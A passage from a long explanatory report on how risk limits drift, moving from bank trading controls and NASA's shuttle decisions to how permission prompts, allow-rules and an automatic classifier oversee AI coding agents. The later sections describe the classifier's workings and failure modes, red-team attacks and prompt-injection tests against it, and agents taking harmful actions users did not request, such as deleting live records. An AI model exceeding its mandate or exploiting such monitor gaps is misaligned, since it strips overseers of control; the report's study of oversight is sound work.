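The Financial Stability Board published its principles on risk appetite in 2013, after most of these losses. It wants limits to be specific, measurable and sensitive to what a portfolio contains. They should also cover concentrations, such as a large exposure to one client or country, which the limits at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office did not. A firm should not simply copy its limits from competitors or from the legal minimum. It should also weigh the benefit of covering every risk against the effort of monitoring so many limits.

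Executives should act on exposures that are close to a limit as well as on breaches. The chief executive should have a policy for telling the board and the supervisor about serious breaches. The board should make sure someone takes appropriate action. Internal auditors check whether staff identify and report breaches. Supervisors should look for evidence that directors did more than "rubber stamp" what management proposed.

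All this improves measurement and escalation, but the principles set no deadline for reducing an exposure and do not require any limit to block a trade. One reason they give for measurable limits is that a firm might otherwise exceed its risk capacity without knowing it. But seven years after the principles were published, Credit Suisse's staff knew for months that Archegos was over its limits.

### A $58 million order becomes $444 billion

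On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion, more than 7,600 times as much. Several kinds of control acted on this same order, so they are unusually easy to compare. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, reconstructed the morning's events in notices published in May 2024.

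The trader wanted to offset part of the risk from a large client trade. One tool for working out which shares to sell was unavailable, so the trader used the desk's order system directly. That system had one field for the value of a basket of shares and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, and the system created a basket of 349 orders across 13 countries.

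A data feed was also down. The field that the trader used to check the total should have shown the units multiplied by the index price. Without the feed, the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on, although other fields showed the correct value.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with 18 visible at a time. The trader could either cancel the whole basket or override all the soft warnings together, and chose to override them. One of them applied to any basket above $100 million, but it was at the bottom of the list and, because market data was missing, showed only a message that the total could not be found. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that gave the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

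| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered them | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order system cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| They could still trade when the trader cancelled the basket | 42 | $24.6 billion |

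Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes, 24 times the intended amount. The sales came from nearly all of the 284 orders that began to trade, including those the system later suspended. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The loss could have been much larger if the trading algorithm had not spread each order over the day.

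The people monitoring the trades did not catch the mistake. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds but did not escalate them. As the market fell, the desk's staff called other desks and read the newswires to find out why. A separate monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader noticed an unexpected position and cancelled the basket.

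The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, the Bank of England announced.

### Hard blocks against soft warnings

Early on, two hard blocks cancelled 56% of the basket by value, while the soft warnings stopped none of it. One block rejected any order above $2 billion in a single share, and the other rejected any order above 200 million shares.

A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and by 2022 its threshold was $4 billion. The London desk got the same block 11 days after the mistake. According to the FCA, a block on orders above 95% of a share's average daily trading volume would also have cancelled the whole basket. Citigroup had such a block, but only for orders that bypassed its trading algorithms.

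Still, a hard block has to be set above the largest order that the desk might legitimately place, which leaves room for large mistakes. A $4 billion limit would have let this trader sell almost 70 times the intended amount. A soft warning can be set much closer to normal trading, but it only works if traders read it, and Citigroup's traders had learned to ignore such warnings. In November 2020, a trader in the same business dismissed a pop-up that turned out to matter, and explained that it appeared frequently. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody monitored whether overrides were appropriate.

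The case shows that this warning was badly designed, but it does not prove that soft warnings are useless, because the regulators did not count the mistakes that traders caught because of a warning. ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, reviewed such controls in 2024. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had them but did not always govern them robustly. ESMA recommends requiring some active input to override a soft block, such as entering the order's details again. If Citigroup's system had prompted the trader to type the value of the basket and compared the answer with its own figure, it would have detected the mismatch between 58 million and 196 billion.

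Hard controls can also become weaker over time. One such control at Citigroup suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight of the orders. It would have suspended more at 5%.

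The Prudential Regulation Authority found that traders in another part of the firm changed the maximum size in a quoting system about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 of the changes were increases, but a hard block works only as a soft one if traders can reset it themselves.

A block can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off a redundant check, and a software bug disabled three other controls at the same time. That May its system generated more than a million orders in one stock, at about 600 a second. An exchange discovered the problem. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the control that would have sent it was off.

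### What the law requires

The American market access rule of 2010 (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 240.15c3–5*, 2011) applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or let customers trade through them. Their controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital threshold, orders with an inappropriate price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

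The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot set its own limit. This requirement does not separate the broker's traders from its risk staff. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, adds that firms should document why they adjust a threshold and make sure temporary changes revert. FINRA has also criticized firms that let an exchange set their thresholds.

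*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to block orders with an abnormal price, value or volume, and to cap the number of messages it sends to an exchange. If a strategy repeats a set number of times, the system must shut down until a designated person turns it back on. Staff may release a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has checked it and a designated person has authorized it.

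The regulation also requires a *kill switch*, which immediately cancels any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders. ESMA expects a single decision to be enough to use it. To cancel only some orders, the firm must know which trader, algorithm or client each one came from. A kill switch cannot reverse a completed trade, and somebody has to realize that it is needed. At Citigroup, the covering desk did not at first connect the falling market with the firm's own orders.

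The same regulation requires an independent risk function, as well as the trader, to monitor algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. Citigroup's alerts arrived almost at once, so speed was not its problem. British rules already required the firm to have suitable limits and to prevent erroneous orders.

### The case against hard blocks

A block can stop a trade that should go through. Citigroup's trader was trying to reduce risk, and if a block had refused a genuine hedge, the firm would have remained exposed to the client's trade. A block on position size should let through trades that shrink the position, so that a firm over its limit can sell. In volatile markets, a tight price threshold suspends ordinary orders, which is presumably why Citigroup's staff loosened theirs. The European procedure for exceptional orders helps, but every exception returns the decision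 to people who may be under pressure to trade.

Traders also work around blocks, sometimes innocently. In May 2018 an exchange rejected a Citigroup order to buy 3.5 million shares because it exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit. Staff split it in two, but only the first part reached the exchange before the market closed, and they missed the alert that the matching sale had failed. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Its own review concluded that the software should have been able to split the order. If firms routinely split orders to fit under a limit, the limit will not restrain someone determined to build a large position. ESMA says traders should not split blocked orders to get around a firm's own hard blocks.

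The most serious objection is that a block on each order cannot detect a slow build-up. In the trading that Eurex questioned, Kerviel bought futures worth nearly €1.2 billion in two hours. At that pace he could have reached €49 billion in about 80 hours of trading without placing any enormous order. The American rule therefore covers total exposure as well as single orders, and the European one also requires limits on whole derivatives positions. But a limit on the total depends on a measure of the total, which someone can falsify or make more lenient. Kerviel's false trades deceived his manager, and they would also have kept a block on the desk's net position from triggering.

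Similarly, ESMA warns that minor recalibrations to a trading algorithm can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It suggests that firms consider retesting whenever they change a threshold or the logic of a kill switch.

### Which control would have caught which loss?

| Control | Where it would probably have helped | Its main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block on each order or basket | Citigroup | Positions that grow through ordinary trades or rising prices |
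| Hard block on the gross position, using the exchange's or clearing house's records | JPMorgan, Société Générale, Barings | Contracts that no exchange or clearing house records |
| Cap on the cash that head office sends to one business | Barings | Positions that need little cash until late |
| Independent checks of trades and prices | Barings, National Australia Bank, Société Générale | Firms that already know the size of the position |
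| Deadline for ending a breach | Credit Suisse, Lehman Brothers, JPMorgan | Managers who raise the limit before the deadline |
| Lower limit whenever a new model gives lower readings | JPMorgan, and Credit Suisse in part | Limits that nobody enforces |

Counting gross positions means adding purchases and sales together instead of subtracting one from the other, so Kerviel's false trades would have made him easier to notice.

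None of these controls would have done much at MF Global, where the directors kept raising the limit. A hard block at $4 billion would have held only until their next vote. A limit tied to the cash the firm had available for margin calls might have worked better, because the directors would have had to find more cash before approving more bonds.

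## Why do capable overseers keep agreeing to the next step?

MF Global's directors kept voting for higher limits on the bond trade even though they had seen estimates of how it could drain the firm's cash, so ignorance does not explain their votes. Overseers may compare each request with the last limit instead of the first, take past success as proof of safety, give in to commercial pressure, or assume that somebody else will say no. More than one of these explanations can be true, but each calls for a different remedy, and some have much better evidence than others.

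### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The most detailed study of this kind of drift concerns the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, the rubber-like seals in a booster rocket's joints. Engineers at the contractor had objected the night before to launching in cold weather, but NASA's managers went ahead. NASA had been finding damage to the seals for years.

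The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first took this for a case of misconduct, as she recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004). She picked the three most controversial apparent rule violations for close study and discovered, more than a year into the project, that NASA's rules had allowed all of them. She then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using an archive of more than 122,000 pages and transcripts of 160 interviews.

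The same five steps recurred: engineers found unexpected damage after a flight, formally recorded it as a possible danger, analyzed it, and formally accepted the risk, and then NASA launched again. The first acceptance set a numerical standard for tolerable damage, and a successful flight made that standard a precedent. Engineers then judged new damage against what they had already accepted, although the original design had allowed for none. Vaughan calls this the *normalization of deviance*, in which people inside an organization come to see as normal what outsiders would see as a dangerous departure from the standard.

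The paperwork made each decision to keep flying look orderly. After severe damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle's boosters, and the project manager waived it before each of the remaining flights that year. At NASA, a waiver was a signed record that staff had carried out an extra review, rather like the approvals that Credit Suisse's staff collected for Archegos. Investigators misread the waivers as contempt for the rule. The engineers who opposed Challenger's final launch had themselves prepared the earlier assessments that accepted the damage.

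Vaughan studied one organization, and chose it because of a disaster. A second case followed in 2003, when NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after years of accepting foam debris strikes during launch. Vaughan's *System Effects* reports that the official investigators found few differences between the organizational causes of the two accidents. But she worked on their staff and they used her research for the comparison, so their finding does not independently confirm hers.

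### Do people overlook a gradual change?

If people judge each step against the last one, they should accept a slow change more readily than a sudden one. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported four laboratory experiments that seemed to confirm this.

Participants saw photographs of jars that each held about $10 in pennies, with an estimate under each photograph. Anyone who approved an estimate had to sign a statement that it was within 10% of the true amount. One group's estimates rose by about 40 cents a round, from $10 to $14, while the other's stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. From round 11 on, both groups saw the same estimates of about $14, which they should have rejected.

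| Experiment | Participants | What earned them money | Approvals after a gradual rise | Approvals after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Approving estimates, at the risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | The same | 43% | 12% |
| 3, half the participants | 148 in total | The same | 56% | 32% |
| 3, the other half | | Taking part, for a fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | Judging the estimates correctly | 19% | 3% |

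In the first experiment, approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents, with a one-in-ten chance of a $5 fine, so on average it paid slightly better than rejecting it. The difference between the groups persisted when participants had no incentive to approve, and even when they earned money by catching errors. In the second experiment, participants also gave their own estimates afterward. Those who had seen the gradual rise estimated $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 in the other group.

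These results should carry almost no weight. Bazerman took part in a direct replication of one of the experiments, which did not confirm the original finding. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas* lists only one replication of the paper, presumably the same one, and records it as failed. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors account for the data behind their joint papers, that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. He added that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that he himself had never had access to the raw data. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* opens a series on evidence of fraud in four papers that Gino co-authored, though the 2009 paper is not among them. Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an Academic Scandal* notes that Gino denies wrongdoing.

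One jump in the published figures was odd from the start. In the first experiment, approvals in the gradual group rose from 26% in round 11 to 61% in round 12, although the estimate on the screen had changed by one cent. Gino and Bazerman suggested that people may grow less sensitive to repeated violations, but this group had already seen inflated estimates for ten rounds.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes four experiments by David Welsh and colleagues, in which people cheated more when the stakes were small and the misdeeds easy to rationalize. PsyPost's *When 'golden opportunity' to bribe arises, it's hard to pass up* (2017) covers four others on bribery, whose results looked more like a "steep cliff" than a slippery slope. Both sets of experiments tested the people who misbehave, while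 a board or a risk team approves what someone else wants to do.

No reliable experiment shows that overseers fail to notice gradual change. The documents from NASA and MF Global suggest that overseers there noticed the change but thought the last approved level was the right thing to compare it with. NASA's engineers measured the damage, and MF Global's directors knew the size of each increase.

### What a clean record proves

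The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Presidential Commission that investigated Challenger, and in an appendix to its 1986 report he blamed past success. NASA had taken the safe return of earlier flights "as evidence of safety" even though damage to the seals was a warning that they were not working as designed, and he compared this to Russian roulette.

Vaughan rejects the comparison because the engineers had analyzed the damage and did not rely on luck alone. But she also found that each safe return strengthened their belief that the seals were safe. She and Feynman disagree mainly about whether NASA's staff were reckless. If they were, NASA could have solved the problem by replacing them, but if Vaughan is right, careful successors following the same procedure would probably have made the same mistake.

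Simple statistics show how much a run of successes is worth. Suppose each task fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last launch. That record alone was compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%, or one flight in eight. NASA's managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000. To support that figure from the flight record, they would have needed some 300,000 flights without a loss.

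For a limit, the size of the loss matters as well as its probability. If a failure costs L, the expected loss per task is at most about 3L/n. Suppose a manager lets an agent risk $1 per task and doubles the amount after every 100 tasks without a failure:

| Tasks without a failure | Possible loss per task (L) | Bound on failure rate (3/n) | Bound on expected loss per task | The same, counting only tasks of the current size |
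|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 | 3% | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| 200 | $2 | 1.5% | $0.03 | $0.06 |
| 300 | $4 | 1% | $0.04 | $0.12 |
| 400 | $8 | 0.75% | $0.06 | $0.24 |
| 500 | $16 | 0.6% | $0.096 | $0.48 |

The track record improves at every step, but from the third row on, the possible expected loss grows. The bound does not rise as long as L grows no faster than n. If the doubling continues, by the thousandth task the agent is risking $512 per task and the bound is $1.54, more than the full amount at stake at the start. The figures are also twice as high when the manager approves a doubling, because L rises immediately and n does not.

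Even this calculation is optimistic, because success on $1 tasks may not predict success on $16 tasks, just as a clean record of buying printer paper is little evidence about buying monitors. A stricter manager would count only tasks of the current size, and so would have no record to go on when the first task of a new size begins. The last column counts this way, and its bound doubles with each increase in size. To hold the bound at three cents, the manager would have to wait for 100 clean tasks at $1, 200 at $2, and so on up to 1,600 at $16. The total is 3,100 tasks instead of 500, which helps explain why people prefer to count the whole record.

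The tasks may not be independent either. A client who meets 250 daily margin calls seems to have a failure rate below about 1.2%. But if share prices rose all year and the real danger is a crash, the 250 days count as roughly one observation, and the exact upper bound on the failure rate is then 95%. Credit Suisse's staff cited Archegos's record of meeting every margin call when they asked for a higher limit.

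Whether a record looks clean also depends on what counts as a failure. NASA could point to 24 successes only because it defined failure as losing a shuttle. If it had also counted damaged seals, it would have had a series of failures to explain.

### Pressure toward the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, explained drift without assuming that anyone misreads the evidence. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the firm, crossing the second gives staff more work than they will accept, and crossing the third causes an accident.

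Managers push work away from the financial boundary by demanding efficiency. Staff push it away from the workload boundary by looking for easier ways to work. Both pressures tend to move work toward the boundary of safe operation. Conditions vary from day to day, so people are always trying small changes, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and the changes that save money or effort tend to last. A safety campaign pushes work back the other way, but only while it lasts.

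Vaughan's interviews show that such pressure can affect decisions even when nobody orders a shortcut. A manager on the booster project told her that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the seals. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost expensive equipment, whereas damage to the seals "didn't have serious economic consequences". Feynman wrote that when engineers could not keep up with the schedule, officials changed the criteria for certifying a flight, often with arguments that sounded logical. The banks felt similar pressure. Lehman stopped enforcing its limit on takeover loans because it was losing deals, and Credit Suisse was afraid of losing Archegos as a client.

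Pressure cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the same people sometimes resisted it. According to Vaughan, NASA always stopped flying to fix problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct. It kept flying when the danger was unclear. Pressure probably matters most in such cases, and a request to raise a limit by 20% is nearly always one of them.

Rasmussen's model is hard to test because it does not predict how fast work will drift or how close work already is to the boundary. His examples include Bhopal and Chernobyl, where the drift ended in catastrophe, but he does not count the firms that faced the same pressure and stayed safe.

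### When nobody sees the whole

Rasmussen gives a more concrete account of divided responsibility, using the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. He traced the accident to decisions in several departments and companies. Equipment added by a shipyard, routinely overloaded trucks and too many passengers all affected the ferry's stability. Managers had moved it to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure, and they pressed the crew to save time. Each decision may have seemed reasonable to the people who made it, but nobody could judge their combined effect.

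Having several layers of protection can make this worse. If one layer fails and the others hold, nothing visibly goes wrong, so the people responsible for the remaining layers do not learn that more now depends on them. Credit Suisse's staff took the same false comfort from the bank's unused right to demand more margin.

Before each launch, NASA held a formal review at which anyone could raise objections. At the lowest level, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the time the review reached the top, it had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and no longer included the contradictory data. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*. Everyone knew about the damage and nobody hid it, but senior officials received a conclusion without the doubts about it. NASA's own safety staff depended for their funding on the organization they were checking. After Challenger, the commission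 called for a safety office with direct authority over all of NASA's safety staff. NASA created the office without that authority, and safety staff at its centers still got their money from the activities they oversaw.

Divided responsibility fits Credit Suisse well and MF Global poorly, because MF Global's directors decided together as one board.

### Money already spent

People may also approve the next step to justify earlier ones. Petrov and colleagues describe the *sunk cost effect*, in which people put more money or time into a failing project to recover or justify what they have already invested. In a 1985 experiment, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft project after a competitor had brought out a better plane. Of the 48 people told that the project was 90% complete, 41 chose to spend the remaining research money on it, compared with only 10 of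 the 60 told that the company had not yet spent anything on the plane.

The participants were answering a question on paper and had no money at stake. The effect resembles what happened at JPMorgan, where traders added to their positions instead of paying to close them. It is less useful for explaining Lehman's increases in 2007 or Credit Suisse's concessions to Archegos, because the overseers had no large loss to recover when they agreed to those changes.

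### When small steps are the right way to learn

Overseers have serious reasons to raise limits gradually. An agent can't prove that it can handle $400 purchases until a manager lets it make some, and raising its limit from $100 to $120 is safer than going straight to $400. NASA was in a similar position with the shuttle, an experimental vehicle that came back from every mission with something unexpected. Its staff had acknowledged before the first flight that some risk would remain whatever they did. If they had insisted on a flight without anomalies, they would have had to stop flying.

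Rasmussen also doubted that wide safety margins would solve the problem, because people under pressure use them up in ways that are hard to predict. He thought it could be safer to work near a boundary that everyone can see, and he wanted people to be able to practice coping there. This was his judgment from years of studying accidents, and he reported no experiment testing it.

Small steps help an overseer learn about some kinds of failure but not others. If an agent wastes $120 on the wrong part, the office manager learns something before the spending cap reaches $400. Credit Suisse, by contrast, had no small default by Archegos to learn from before the large one.

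Overseers also need to see the result of one step before they decide on the next. MF Global's board voted on each increase long before the bonds matured, so it repeatedly extended a trade whose outcome it did not yet know. A firm must also be able to withstand a failure at the new level and return to the old level afterward, and MF Global could not easily do either.

The shuttle program met one of these conditions better than the banks did. Its engineers could measure the damage to the seals on recovered boosters, often before they had to decide on the next launch. They learned little from these measurements because they kept revising the standard for acceptable damage as the results came in. Small steps can reveal a boundary only if somebody decides in advance which result would mean stopping, and then stops when it occurs.

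## How fast is the authority of AI agents widening, and does human approval restrain it?

MF Global's board raised its bond limit four times in nine months, whereas a programmer working with an AI agent may answer dozens of permission prompts in a day. Each answer determines what the agent may do next. Coding agents offer the best evidence on how these decisions affect an agent's authority over time, because programmers adopted agents early and the software can record every answer. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code and so has an interest in the results.

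### What users allow as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from complete Claude Code sessions and from a sample of about a million *tool calls* made by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the material instead of reading it themselves.

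| Measure | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action ran without a prompt | About 20%, for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, for users with about 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5%, for users with around 10 sessions | About 9%, for more experienced users |
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes, in late September 2025 | Over 45 minutes, in early January 2026 |

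A *turn* lasts from the user's message until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The last row describes only about one turn in a thousand. The median turn length was around 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

The longest turns grew smoothly, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. The company concluded that the growth came partly from users coming to trust the agent with more ambitious work, and not only from better models. It thinks existing models could handle more autonomy than users give them.

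The other two rows compare users by experience, so they do not show how fast authority widened from month to month. They may also overstate how much individual users change. The study, published in mid-February, covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred to skip approval prompts from the start.

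### Are users watching less, or watching differently?

One worry is that users stop checking because nothing has gone wrong yet. Anthropic thinks it more likely that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, intervening when necessary. The rise in interruptions fits this explanation, since users who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less.

But interruptions would probably rise even if users paid less attention overall. Users who approve every action have little need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by rejecting a prompt, but once they turn the prompts off, they can stop it only by interrupting. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

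In 32% of interruptions, users wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. None of the common reasons was specifically about preventing harm. The interruptions show that people were steering the work, but not that they would have noticed a dangerous command.

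Stopping an agent halfway is good enough if the user can undo what it has done. Claude classified only 0.8% of the sampled tool calls as irreversible, but that is about 8,000 in a sample of a million. People also seemed to be less involved in harder work, with some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

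Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives some support to the more reassuring reading. It covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. People who knew their subject well delegated more. Each of their messages set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices, and their sessions succeeded more often. So at least some of the delegation came from people well placed to judge the results.

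The same study shows that an agent's exposure can grow even when its permissions stay the same. The share of sessions spent deploying, configuring or running software rose from 14% to 21%, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. Permission to run commands matters more when those commands affect a live system rather than a test program.

### Allow-rules with almost no limit

Users can also widen the mandate permanently by saving allow-rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created an allow-rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

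Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed the agent to run an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent because an interpreter carries out whatever code it receives. If these percentages refer to all active users, as they seem to, about 97% of the people who saved a rule had one with almost no limit. A user may only want the agent to run a harmless test script without asking, but the rule also covers a later script that deletes files.

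The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. At that rate it would go from half of all users to everyone in about a year, so the growth would have to slow. A quarter of interactive sessions also began in a mode that bypasses the prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

This is limit drift through approved increases. Unlike a bank's trader, the person who wanted fewer interruptions could usually approve the increase alone. Anthropic's customers can have an administrator set the permissions for everyone, which is closer to a bank's independent risk function.

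### From permission prompts to an automatic check

Anthropic then changed the default itself. In about seven months, Claude Code went from asking the user about most actions to asking about few of them:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Before March 2026 | Claude Code asks before running most commands or changing files, unless the user has set it not to |
| March 2026 | Users can choose *auto mode*, in which a second model reviews actions instead |
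| 14 August 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default for new sessions on several paid plans |
| 22 October 2026 | Anthropic announces that auto mode will become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week |

Auto mode has since become the default more widely. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the current version of Claude Code starts in auto mode on every plan, both in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Users and administrators can still choose a different mode.

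According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, run immediately. Edits to files within the project also run immediately, because programmers can review and undo them. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites, go to a *classifier*, a language model that decides whether to allow them.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because these could be persuasive but wrong. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

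The agent cannot override this block, but the block depends on a model's judgment, so it sometimes fails. Claude Code also has *deny rules*, which forbid chosen actions in every mode, including the one that bypasses approval prompts.

Auto mode narrowed an agent's authority for users who had bypassed the prompts, because it added a check, but widened it for users who had read them, because it removed one. It also suspends the broadest allow-rules, which would let commands skip the classifier. The rules stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

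### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. Neither figure proves that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. To find out what people miss, someone has to show them requests they should refuse.

Anthropic ran this test with 1,053 professional testers, whom it paid through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode.

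The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often each caught a command that the other let through, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

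The table suggests that asking a person as well would have added very little. Auto mode and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They caught six, perhaps because the commands that auto mode missed were also hard for people to recognize.

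The testers also became less careful during a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Citigroup's traders had similarly learned to dismiss pop-up warnings. Part of the testers' decline could be because people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth.

The 13.6% figure may be too low for a programmer working on a company's live database, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and were probably keen to finish. Or it may be too high, because the testers knew that someone was assessing them and each session contained a dangerous prompt, while a programmer may go months without seeing one. The experiment is good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger in a stream of routine requests, but weaker evidence of how often they do so at work.

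Auto mode's 89% may also overstate how well it works, because the commands were clearly dangerous. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions where an agent went beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might count approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. The banks loosened their trading limits in much the same way, with each approval serving as a reason for the next.

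False alarms matter too, because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff. Most people could tolerate that rate, although a session with several hundred actions would still have one or two wrong blocks if every action went through the check.

### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the users had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm each session involved and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

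These figures avoid the artificial setting of the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have kept manual approval. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and 10 in each involved serious harm. If the systems flagged 160 manually approved sessions and 420 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish rates for all sessions or assign users to a mode at random.

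Two outside firms did some of the testing, which helps with the problem of a company judging its own product. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried to get harmful actions past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were deliberately harder than ordinary use.

Trajectory Labs tested whether malicious instructions hidden in outside material, such as web pages, could misdirect the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with the prompts bypassed and no extra safeguards, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

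There is good evidence that auto mode is safer than a tired user clicking through prompts, but much less evidence that it is safer than a careful user. In March Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who reviewed every action carefully, and recommended it mainly to people who had turned the prompts off. By August Anthropic was comparing auto mode with the average user and making it the default for both groups.

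This comparison was sensible for choosing a default, because restoring the prompts would not make people read them. But it measured the automatic check against users who had already become less attentive. NASA's engineers likewise judged new damage to the shuttle's seals by the damage they had already accepted. An automatic check can do much better than inattentive users and still miss actions the prompts were meant to catch. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

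### Do people judge plans better than commands?

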